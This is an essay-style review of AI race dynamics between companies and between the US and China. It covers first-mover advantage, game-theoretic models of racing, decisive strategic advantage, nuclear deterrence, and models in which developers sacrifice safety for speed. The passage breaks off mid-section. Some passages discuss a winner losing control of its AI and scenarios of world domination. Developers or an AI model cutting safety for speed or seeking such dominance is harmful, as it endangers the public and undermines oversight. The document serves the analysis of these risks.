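# The AI arms race as a strategic dynamic: first-mover advantage, instability, and premature or misdirected programmes

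## What an AI race is, and what is uncertain about its end

An AI race is a competition among companies and states to develop the most capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The competitors are a handful of technology companies, most of them American, and the governments of the United States and China. Several say their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Some also aim for superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about when anyone will build such systems, what method would produce them, and what their owner could do with them. Strategists and economists study the competition because rivals facing such uncertainty can do badly even when each acts sensibly. They may take too few precautions, spend heavily on the wrong method,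 or rush in ways that alarm one another and lead to open conflict.

### An arms race and an innovation race at once

In an arms race, states build up military capability in response to one another, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. Neither country could end the race by getting ahead, because a lead in ships lasted only until the rival's next building programme. In an innovation race, such as one between two drug firms seeking the same patent, most of the reward goes to whoever makes a discovery first. The race ends with that discovery, and a firm that makes it a week later may get nothing.

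The competition in AI has features of both. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts two "barely controlled" races, one among about five companies (he allows that there may be as few as two or as many as a dozen) and the other between the two superpowers. The companies are after a new market and have bet heavily that it will be large. Ferguson takes a high estimate of their capital spending, $9 trillion over five years, and calculates that a 10 per cent return would require $900 billion of profit a year, which implies about $2.7 trillion of revenue. He calls that ambitious, "to say the least". The two governments want economic weight, military strength and a say over the rules that other countries adopt.

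The race between companies and the race between superpowers are hard to separate. Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in 2026, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. A bank can use such a model to find holes before thieves do, but it looks like a weapon to a foreign government, and Ferguson thinks that Mythos matters much more for the superpowers' race than for the companies'. The superpowers' race also influences the companies' race. Leading the Future, a political action committee with backing from the technology industry, opposes domestic AI rules, arguing that they would let China pull ahead.

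### How governments took up the language of a race

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released an AI plan that opens with the aim of building the country's "first-mover advantage", the extra benefit of reaching a capability before rivals do (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The State Council also hoped for "leapfrog development", in which a competitor that is behind overtakes the leader, often by a different technical route. It acknowledged that China was behind and lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, among other areas. The plan's targets concern China's rank and the size of its AI industry, and none describes a machine whose completion would end the race. China was to be level with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a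 core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

In November 2024, a body that advises Congress on relations with China proposed a goal of that other sort. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) opens with a request that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, modelled on the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the secretary of defense to give the necessary equipment a "DX rating", which puts an order ahead of others in the suppliers' queue. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and described a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China, at a time when neither Congress nor the Trump administration meant to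 regulate the industry much.

US national policy adopted the language of a race in July 2025, when the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Three senior officials wrote in the introduction that the United States and its allies had to win the AI race, just as "we won the space race". They argued that whoever had the largest "AI ecosystem" would set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. The plan's measures for winning included fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and power supply, and the export of American AI to allies.

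Most of the outside observers The Hill consulted that month agreed with the administration that there is a race and that it matters. Rachel Lomasky (2025), in *America's AI Race*, agreed that being first brings advantages but denied that the contest is winner-take-all. The two governments may be competing, but it isn't clear that they have the same goal, since a commission on one side asks for a sprint to AGI while a cabinet on the other sets industrial targets. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

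### Four things the competitors do not know

The comparison with the space race understates how uncertain an AI race is. In 1961 President Kennedy set the United States the goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out, and everyone would know when that had happened. Engineers argued into 1962 about whether to fly there directly or to dock two craft on the way, but known physics allowed either. Both sides understood that the prize was mostly prestige. Only the rival's progress was unclear, because the Soviet government kept its lunar programme secret. In an AI race, it is uncertain what would count as finishing, whether known science is enough to get there, what the winner would gain, and how far rivals have got.

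It is doubtful that an AI race has a finish line. The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", but a system could meet the first condition and fail the second. Rendall and colleagues require only that AGI match the most competent humans on most tasks. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI could outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that many observers now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it has already arrived. If those few are right, a government that launches a crash programme now will be pursuing something that already exists. "Dominance", the goal of the White House, has no end point because a country has to keep holding it, as Britain had to keep holding its lead in battleships. White House officials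 also wrote that the present bottleneck is less the supply of models than their slow adoption by large organisations, and a contest in adoption has no end date either.

The technical route to superintelligence is also uncertain. Deep learning has dominated the field for at least a decade, with developers steadily improving performance by feeding more data and computing power into large networks. This approach may lead all the way to superintelligence, or it may stall, for which Ferguson gives two possible reasons. Large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, may suffer from an inherent "loss of plasticity", a fading ability to learn new things, and developers may run short of training data unless machines generate more. Views of the right route can also change. The State Council's 2017 plan called for major breakthroughs by 2030 in brain-inspired intelligence,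 autonomous systems, swarms, and hybrids of human and machine. Nine years later, the leading models are large language models. The plan covered several fields, including natural language, but a government that had invested only in swarms would have had little to show for it.

Writers disagree about what the winner of an AI race would gain. Some expect a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Several analysts in Rendall and colleagues' survey of the debate worry that advanced AI could find and destroy the missile submarines a nuclear power relies on to retaliate after an attack, leaving the loser defenceless. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence, and others think that spies would soon steal whatever the leader had. The prize could therefore be anything from world domination to a brief head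 start. Rendall and colleagues worry most that the winner would lose control of the system it had built, in which case winning may be worse than gaining nothing.

Finally, nobody knows exactly how close the rivals are. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Satellite photographs of a data centre reveal little about what the models inside can do. Anthropic estimated that open-source developers, foreign programmes and others would match Mythos within six to eighteen months, but Ferguson, who reports the estimate, suspected that OpenAI had matched it already. The White House recommended that intelligence agencies give priority to collecting information on foreign frontier AI projects, which suggests that the government is unsure of its lead.

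### Starting too early, or in the wrong direction

These doubts matter because competitors have to commit money, people and reputations before anyone can resolve them. A programme is premature if its sponsors begin or deploy it while they would still gain more from waiting and learning than from speed. A misdirected programme pursues a goal or uses a method that its sponsors would not have chosen without the race.

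A simple calculation illustrates the first definition. Suppose a government wants a system worth 30 to it. There are two technical routes, only one of which works, and a programme on either costs 10. The government has no idea which route works. If it starts at once, it gets 30 half the time and pays 10 every time, for an average gain of 5. If a year of research would reveal the right route, waiting would bring a gain of 20 (30 minus 10). The difference of 15 is the option value of waiting, which is what a sponsor gains by delaying a commitment until it knows more.

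Now suppose a rival has probability *q* of taking the whole prize during that year, and that an immediate start on the right route would beat it. Waiting is then worth 20 × (1 − *q*), which drops below 5 once *q* passes three quarters. At any lower *q*, the immediate start is premature. A race can therefore make an early start correct if the rival is close enough. But a sponsor who wrongly believes the rival is that close will start too early, and in AI it is hard to tell how close a rival is.

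Misdirection is harder to establish because it depends on what the sponsors would have done without the race. A health ministry might, for example, plan to spend its budget on getting existing AI into hospitals, then spend it on a very large language model instead because a neighbouring country is building one. That programme would be misdirected even if the model worked well. A programme that fails may still have been a reasonable choice given what was known at the time, even without a race. Competition can also push sponsors towards a better goal than the one they had.

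### Why competitors race anyway

Two sponsors can each do the calculation above correctly, start early, and end up worse off than if neither had. The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model of this in game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, but both would do better if they both kept silent. In the version below, A and B are two AI developers or two states, and holding back means taking precautions and waiting for evidence. The figures are invented, and only their order matters. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's.

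| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better by one point in either case, so A doesn't need to predict what B will do, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This outcome is the only equilibrium in the table, meaning the only set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. A promise from B to hold back would not help, because A would still do better by racing if B kept its word.

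However, the result can be bad even if no state is greedy. In the security dilemma, one state's effort to be safer makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. A government that acquires a model such as Mythos to find holes in its own networks can also use it to find holes in everyone else's, and its neighbours cannot tell which it intends. Ferguson thinks Beijing must feel considerable insecurity at the prospect of the United States reaching AGI first, and that this fear is rational. Rendall and colleagues think the possibility that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world might be enough to set off an intense security dilemma.

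Lowering the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2 captures the difference. Each side now prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, though mutual racing remains one too. Game theorists call this the stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to settle for a hare each. If A puts the chance that B will hold back at *p*, then holding back is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A should therefore hold back only if *p* is above one half. Inspections or a credible treaty can get both sides to stop by giving each enough confidence that the other will hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, they would also have to attach a penalty to racing.

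Which table fits AI depends largely on the payoff for racing alone, which is a guess about how much winning is worth. People who expect the winner to dominate all rivals will put it at 4, or even 40, while those who expect the lead to disappear within months, or the winner to lose control of its AI, will put it much lower.

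## What being first would be worth

People who think winning an AI race would be valuable make claims of very different strength. The mildest is that the first company to build a much better system will earn more than its rivals. A bolder claim is that the first state to have such a system will win battles it would otherwise have lost. The boldest is that the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Evidence for the mildest claim does little to support the boldest, and even the mildest is less certain than it sounds.

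### Commercial advantage

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) identifies three ways a firm can benefit from entering a market first. It may keep a technological lead by learning faster or winning patents. It may secure scarce assets, such as good sites or raw materials, before its rivals do. And its customers may find it costly to switch to a later brand. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. An AI developer can hope for some of each advantage. For example, it can sign up researchers and electricity supplies early, and a bank that has built its software around one company's model will have to rewrite some of it before using another's.

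Followers have advantages too. They can free-ride on the pioneer's spending, and they enter knowing more about which technology works and what customers want. A sudden change in technology can give them a new way in, while the pioneer may be too set in its habits to respond. Copying is also cheaper than inventing. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) cites research by Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65 per cent of what it had cost the pioneer. They duplicated 60 per cent of such innovations within four years.

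Whether being first helps on balance depends a good deal on which firms researchers count as first. Lieberman and Montgomery (1998), in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, describe a historical study of 36 product categories by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, in which 47 per cent of pioneers failed and the average pioneer had only a tenth of the market. Early market leaders, whether or not they had entered first, failed only 8 per cent of the time and held an average of 28 per cent of the market. Many earlier studies had probably mistaken these early leaders for pioneers. Lieberman and Montgomery also question Golder and Tellis's classifications, since they treat Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines when it could equally be the pioneer of plain-paper copying.

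They also report that Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon analysed 90 published tests for the effect of four doubtful research practices, including measuring success by market share and ignoring differences in the firms' abilities. A study that used all four had a 99 per cent chance of finding that pioneers did better, compared with 8 per cent for a study that used none.

Pioneers seem to do best where technology changes slowly. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026) describes research on European mobile telephone companies, which found that the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantage in both market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Digital Equipment Corporation similarly led the market in minicomputers until personal computers replaced them. Samsung was an exception. It earned high profits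 at the start of each generation of memory chips, while it had few competitors, and spent them on being first to the next. An AI company could try the same, but it would have to keep winning in a field where the technology changes very quickly. After nearly four decades, Lieberman's verdict is that "on balance, first-movers don't do well".

### Military advantage

A short technological lead might be worth more to a state at war than to a company, because a war can end before the loser has time to copy the winner's technology. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War. He notes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition with no real advantage in numbers destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while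 Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If progress ran at ten times its usual speed, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 to 30 ordinary years, about the gap between the coalition and Iraq in the Gulf War. A six-month lead would be worth five ordinary years. For it to match even a 20-year gap, progress would have to run at 40 times its usual speed.

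The Gulf War example is weaker than the casualty figures make it seem. The coalition's advantage came from equipment it had already built and trained with, whereas a state whose AI has just designed a better tank still has to build it and train crews. Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the technology had such lopsided effects because Iraqi units made serious mistakes that well-trained troops could exploit. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons with which to deter an attack.

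Few people deny that better AI would help an army. James Fearon, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, accepts that an early adopter could gain a good deal, as Azerbaijan did when drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He expects the main gains in aiming conventional weapons and in hacking an enemy's military systems, and he thinks a Chinese lead in targeting could matter in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AI will help defenders more, because attackers have to cross ground and expose themselves. Hacking might also discourage attacks, because a commander who cannot tell whether an enemy has tampered with his systems has less reason to trust a complicated plan. Fearon regards all this as "nothing particularly new" in the history of military technology.

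### How a fixed lead could become a decisive one

The boldest claim about being first is that it would bring a "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced this now usual term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for an advantage large enough to allow "complete world domination". Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) begins with an objection he had often heard, that no single project is likely to out-invent the rest of the world combined. On this view, progress will spread among many projects through trade and theft, as it did in the Industrial Revolution, and weaker powers will form coalitions against the front runner.

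The main reply is that AI may take over AI research. Suppose a developer normally needs twelve months to build its next model, but its current model does enough of the programming to cut that to nine. The new model is even better at programming, so its successor takes six months, and the one after that takes three. Better AI could also improve chip design and production, which would speed up the cycle further. According to Rendall and colleagues, the coding agents that AI companies already rely on are arguably an early stage of this. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people on most tasks.

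Such an acceleration would change what a lead is worth even if the laggard fell no further behind in time. Suppose the laggard follows the leader's path *L* months later, and capability doubles every *D* months. The leader's capability has doubled *L*/*D* times since it was at the laggard's current level, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*).

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead | Leader's advantage with a two-month lead |
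|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 4 times |

A leader that stays six months ahead of its rival therefore goes from being 1.4 times as capable to 64 times. This is why Aschenbrenner can write that a lead of "mere months" might be decisive if progress becomes explosive, though his comparison with the Gulf War uses a lead of a year or more.

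The calculation assumes that capability is a single quantity that can double, but nobody has a scale of that kind for AI in general. A developer with 64 times as many artificial researchers might not get 64 times as much research if most of them are waiting for the same few experiments to finish. The calculation also assumes that progress continues. If the leader reaches a limit and stops, a laggard six months behind will catch up six months later, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then. Finally, it assumes that the lead stays at six months, which requires that the laggard neither steals the leader's work nor finds a shorter route.

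Aschenbrenner wants to use part of the lead for safety. A country two years ahead could delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure it could control its systems, while a country only two months ahead could not. In the table, a six-month delay at the fastest rate means giving up a factor of 64. A cautious leader would therefore benefit most from its lead at the time when giving up any of it would set the country back most.

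### Whether nuclear weapons would cancel the lead

Fearon doubts that even a ratio of 64 would give its holder control over a state with nuclear weapons, because such a state can destroy an invader's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population less than half of South Korea's and 2 per cent of China's, but its warheads make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

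To escape mutual nuclear deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or an almost perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at nearly the same time, and the state would have to find them all first. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Fearon cannot see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the probability of success.

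He thinks a perfect defence would be even harder. It would have to stop hypersonic missiles that change course at random and bombs smuggled in among drug shipments. The weaker side could make either task harder in many ways, such as using decoys and cutting its command systems off from outside networks. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

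Aschenbrenner thinks that better sensors could find even the quietest of today's submarines. He imagines millions of mouse-sized drones creeping up on an enemy's nuclear forces, and robot factories turning out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Fearon objects that this style of argument has no rules. If one may assume any ability that the laws of physics permit, no policy could protect anyone, and racing for such powers would make little sense, since nobody could trust their own government with them. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare is now a real danger.

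They have a point, but it does not make Aschenbrenner's drones any more likely. Fearon's case has two other weaknesses. First, he relies on states responding to new threats, and he accepts that the speed of their response depends on politics and organisation. A navy that needs ten years to build a new submarine may be too late if the leader's advantage appears in six months, although its existing submarines would still be hard to find. Second, most countries have no nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, the leader could not dominate the United States, China or North Korea, but he does not claim the same of Brazil. Nuclear weapons also do not protect a company that falls behind its rivals.

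The later section on attack and war covers whether a rival would attack the leader before any of this happened.

### Whether the inventor gets the benefit

A different objection is that states gain from using a technology widely, and the inventor is often not the best user. Michael Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. If companies develop most of it for civilian customers, and armies can use similar algorithms, it will spread quickly and being first will matter little. Purely military applications would be harder to copy, but an armed force still has to reorganise to use them. Britain had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flat deck in 1918, but Japan and the United States made carriers the centre of their fleets in the Second World War.

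Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals before 1914, yet the United States became the leading economic power, in Ding's account by spreading machine tools and the engineers who could use them through many industries. Japan excelled at memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, but the United States put computers to use more widely. On this view, the country likely to gain most from AI is the one that trains large numbers of ordinary engineers, even if another country has the best model.

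A country can lose a laboratory lead by adopting new systems slowly. Suppose the leader is six months ahead in the laboratory, but its armed forces take 18 months to put a new system into service while the laggard's take nine. The laggard will have the system in service three months before the leader does.

With software, an AI that can do an engineer's job may be able to install itself, so believers in a decisive lead can argue that AI would spread faster than earlier technologies, which people had to learn. Fearon thinks this argument is much weaker for weapons and institutions. Even if an AI produced a brilliant idea for a swarm of drones, people would still have to build factories, and officials with conflicting interests would have to settle thousands of details about production and training. He suspects that the largest military benefit would go to whichever country used AI to make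 its defence industry far more efficient, and that this would depend more on the quality of its government than on its AI.

Theft would shorten the lead directly. At monthly doubling, a laggard that steals enough to cut its delay from six months to two reduces the leader's advantage from 64 times to four. If it steals the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, it has the same model as the leader. Aschenbrenner agrees with the sceptics about this risk. He thought in 2024 that American laboratories were so badly protected that China could easily steal their key algorithms, and that a thief who took fewer precautions than the leader might reach superintelligence first. His argument for racing is therefore also an argument for securing the laboratories, since the country could not otherwise keep its lead. Imitation can have a similar effect without any crime, and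 the section on the gap between the United States and China covers how fast Chinese developers have followed.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s is one fair test of whether a large lead gives control. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those 49 months, the United States alone had by far the most destructive weapon ever made, and its main rival had just lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War.

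While the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it had surprisingly little success in making the Soviet Union obey. In those years the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on eastern Europe, backed a communist coup in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. In July 1948 the United States sent B-29 bombers, the type that had attacked Hiroshima, to bases in Britain, but the blockade lasted another ten months. The bomb may have made Stalin more careful, for instance about shooting at the aircraft that supplied Berlin, but it is hard to say how much.

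One reason is that the lead was smaller than it looked. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself bring about a surrender. Meanwhile the Soviet army might have overrun much of western Europe.

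The other reason is that President Truman did not try to use the nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union. The case shows that a large lead does not automatically give control, but not what a more ruthless government would have gained, especially one that had waited until it had several hundred bombs.

The lead also ended sooner than Washington expected. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American project, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. As late as July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet test.

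Aschenbrenner cites the nuclear case as a precedent for what he wants. He says the United States used its lead to offer other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to build bombs. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968, nearly two decades after the US monopoly ended, and the Soviet Union was one of its sponsors. The treaty is better evidence that two rivals can cooperate when they share an interest.

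A lead in AI could be worth either more or less than the American lead in atomic weapons was. An atomic bomb did not help anyone design the next one, so the American lead never compounded as a lead in AI might. But the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and plutonium plants after it had the design, whereas a country that stole an AI model would need computers to run it, and China already has many.

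### Where the two sides really differ

Fearon and Aschenbrenner disagree less about AI than their conclusions suggest. Fearon says that his argument does not depend on when superintelligence arrives, and he is willing to assume that it will. He could accept every figure in the table and still deny that the leader would control a nuclear power. Their disagreement is about whether anyone could reliably find submarines and mobile launchers that an enemy was trying to hide, and whether the enemy would have time to hide them better. A navy could learn something about the first question by using AI to hunt for its own submarines, but it would be unlikely to publish the result.

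The dispute with Horowitz and Ding is about how long it takes to get from a model to a working factory or a trained brigade, and whether AI will shorten that time as much as it shortens research. If research speeds up tenfold and construction stays at the same pace, the leader will produce good designs faster than it can build them.

The case that a lead of only a few months would be decisive depends on the doubling time. It is possible to measure how much AI speeds up a developer's own research, and how much of that gain is lost while researchers wait for chips and experiments. Because of these delays, a company whose programmers work twice as fast will not necessarily halve the time to its next model.

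## Models in which speed is bought with safety

How much a competitor expects to gain from winning also affects how much danger it will accept. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt show this only crudely, because they offer two choices. A real developer can take more precautions or fewer, depending on how far ahead it is, what it knows about its rivals and how much it would mind losing to them. Since 2013, economists, philosophers and political scientists have built models in which competitors decide how much safety to give up for speed. (The next section covers economic models of racing without safety.) In nearly all of them, competition can make everybody less careful than they would be alone. But their results conflict on whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one, whether secrecy helps, and whether two states that both fear a catastrophe would stop.

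### How a narrow lead makes the leader reckless

Most of this work builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and picks a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

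Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a level just under *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with probability *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what the laggard gets if it does. The laggard therefore overtakes if

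*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

To stay in front, the leader has to keep its safety at or below Δ/*e*. It has no reason to go lower, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead is larger than *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With an enmity of 0.8, a leader ahead by 0.2 can set its safety no higher than 0.25 without giving the laggard a reason to overtake, so the race ends in disaster three times out of four. At that level, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.05 whether it overtakes (0.25 − 0.2) or stays behind (0.25 × 0.2). If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the laggard could win with safety of nearly 0.3, which is much better for it than the 0.1 it would get by staying behind. A leader ahead by 0.4 can set its safety at 0.5, and one ahead by 0.8 can be completely safe. Halving the enmity would raise the leader's safety as much as doubling its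 lead.

The danger does not change who wins. If both teams took every precaution, the leader would still finish first, with a payoff of 1, and the laggard would get 0.2. With a lead of 0.2, competition cuts these payoffs to 0.25 and 0.05. The laggard never builds anything, but the leader has to guard against the possibility that it will.

The three-in-four figure is not a forecast. The model measures capability and safety on the same scale, so a team that chooses complete safety gives up exactly one unit of capability, and nobody knows how large a real developer's lead is in those units.

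### What rivals know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take fewer precautions when they know more. In their model, each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a number *µ*. When *µ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, and skimping on precautions gains a team little. With enmity set at 0.8, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | *µ* | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
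|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 5 | 2 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 10 | 0% | 1.1% | 8% |
| 5 | 10 | 0% | 0.2% | 18% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. A team that does not know its own capability cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it the race, so it cuts fewer. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to this position, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it.

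The two right-hand columns differ because different teams take the risks. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones are reckless, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When all capabilities are public, the leader is reckless whenever the runner-up is close. Adding teams makes a close runner-up more likely and a weak winner less likely. Going from two teams to five at *µ* = 10 therefore raises the risk from 8 to 18 per cent if capabilities are public, but lowers it from 1.1 to 0.2 per cent if they are private.

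Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between rivals, encouraging teams to merge, and favouring technical approaches in which reckless risk-taking gives a team little advantage. They also suggest that teams keep their progress secret where skill matters a great deal or rivals are very hostile to each other.

Their case for secrecy depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the outcome partly random. If one of two states leads in score by *d*, it wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive the race is. With *d* at 0.2, the leader wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if *m* is 5, and 98 per cent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the Δ/*e* of the older model. The laggard's approaches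 only (1 − *e*) times that, or 0.05 in the first example above, so a win by the laggard would be extremely dangerous.

More decisive races are usually riskier, because a small reduction in safety raises the chance of winning by more. When capabilities are revealed, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but those that discover they are nearly level cut their precautions drastically. In one set of simulations, with an enmity of 0.9, openness is safer than private knowledge until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous beyond that. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states should disclose their capabilities while a technology is new and success depends largely on luck, but that secrecy is safer near the end, when everyone knows what remains to be done. They also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can create danger by persuading states that the race is more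 decisive than it is.

They use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the harm that secrecy can do. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was behind and built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This is a good example of a state rushing because it misjudged its rival, but it is weaker evidence for the model, because building more missiles is not the same as taking fewer precautions with each one.

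### Near and distant finish lines

In these models each competitor chooses once, but *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into rounds, with a small benefit in each and a large prize at the end. A reckless developer works *v* times as fast as a safe one and saves the cost of precautions, but it runs a risk *r* of a setback that wipes out its own gains. In each round it may also be caught and lose that round's benefit. Developers tend to copy strategies that are doing well rather than calculate an equilibrium, and Han and colleagues work out which strategies spread.

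The result depends on how many rounds it takes to win the prize. In the main example, the prize is worth 10,000 and each round brings a benefit of 4. If winning takes 100 rounds, the prize averages 100 a round, and speed matters most. If it takes a million rounds, the prize adds only 0.01 a round, and safe developers generally do better unless setbacks and detection are both unlikely.

When the finish is near, two thresholds follow from simple arithmetic. Two developers of the same kind share the prize. If both are reckless, they reach it *v* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *r*, so they earn *v*(1 − *r*) times as much per round as a safe pair. The pair is therefore better off safe if *r* is above 1 − 1/*v*. However, a reckless developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half. A developer equally likely to meet either kind therefore earns 3*v*(1 − *r*) times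 as much by being reckless, and recklessness spreads unless *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*).

If recklessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, developers choose safety without regulation. Between 0.33 and 0.78, regulation helps because developers become reckless even though they would all be better off if they were all safe. Below 0.33, Han and colleagues argue that regulation does harm, because everyone gains from reaching the prize sooner. When the prize is a long way off, they even find conditions in which governments should encourage risk-taking. The section on laboratory experiments and war games describes how people play games of this kind.

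The argument against regulation depends on measuring welfare by the developers' average payoff. A firm in a hurry may accept a three in ten chance of losing everything, but the public would not if the setback were a lethal accident. Han and colleagues report that their results hold when the developers share the setback among themselves, but this still leaves out harm to people outside the race.

### When a laggard gambles

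A longer race also gives competitors time to learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states whose knowledge grows at random intervals. In every period, each state decides whether to use the technology or wait and, if it goes ahead, how powerful a version to use. Until a state has fully mastered the technology, the most powerful version it can build is the one most likely to cause a disaster.

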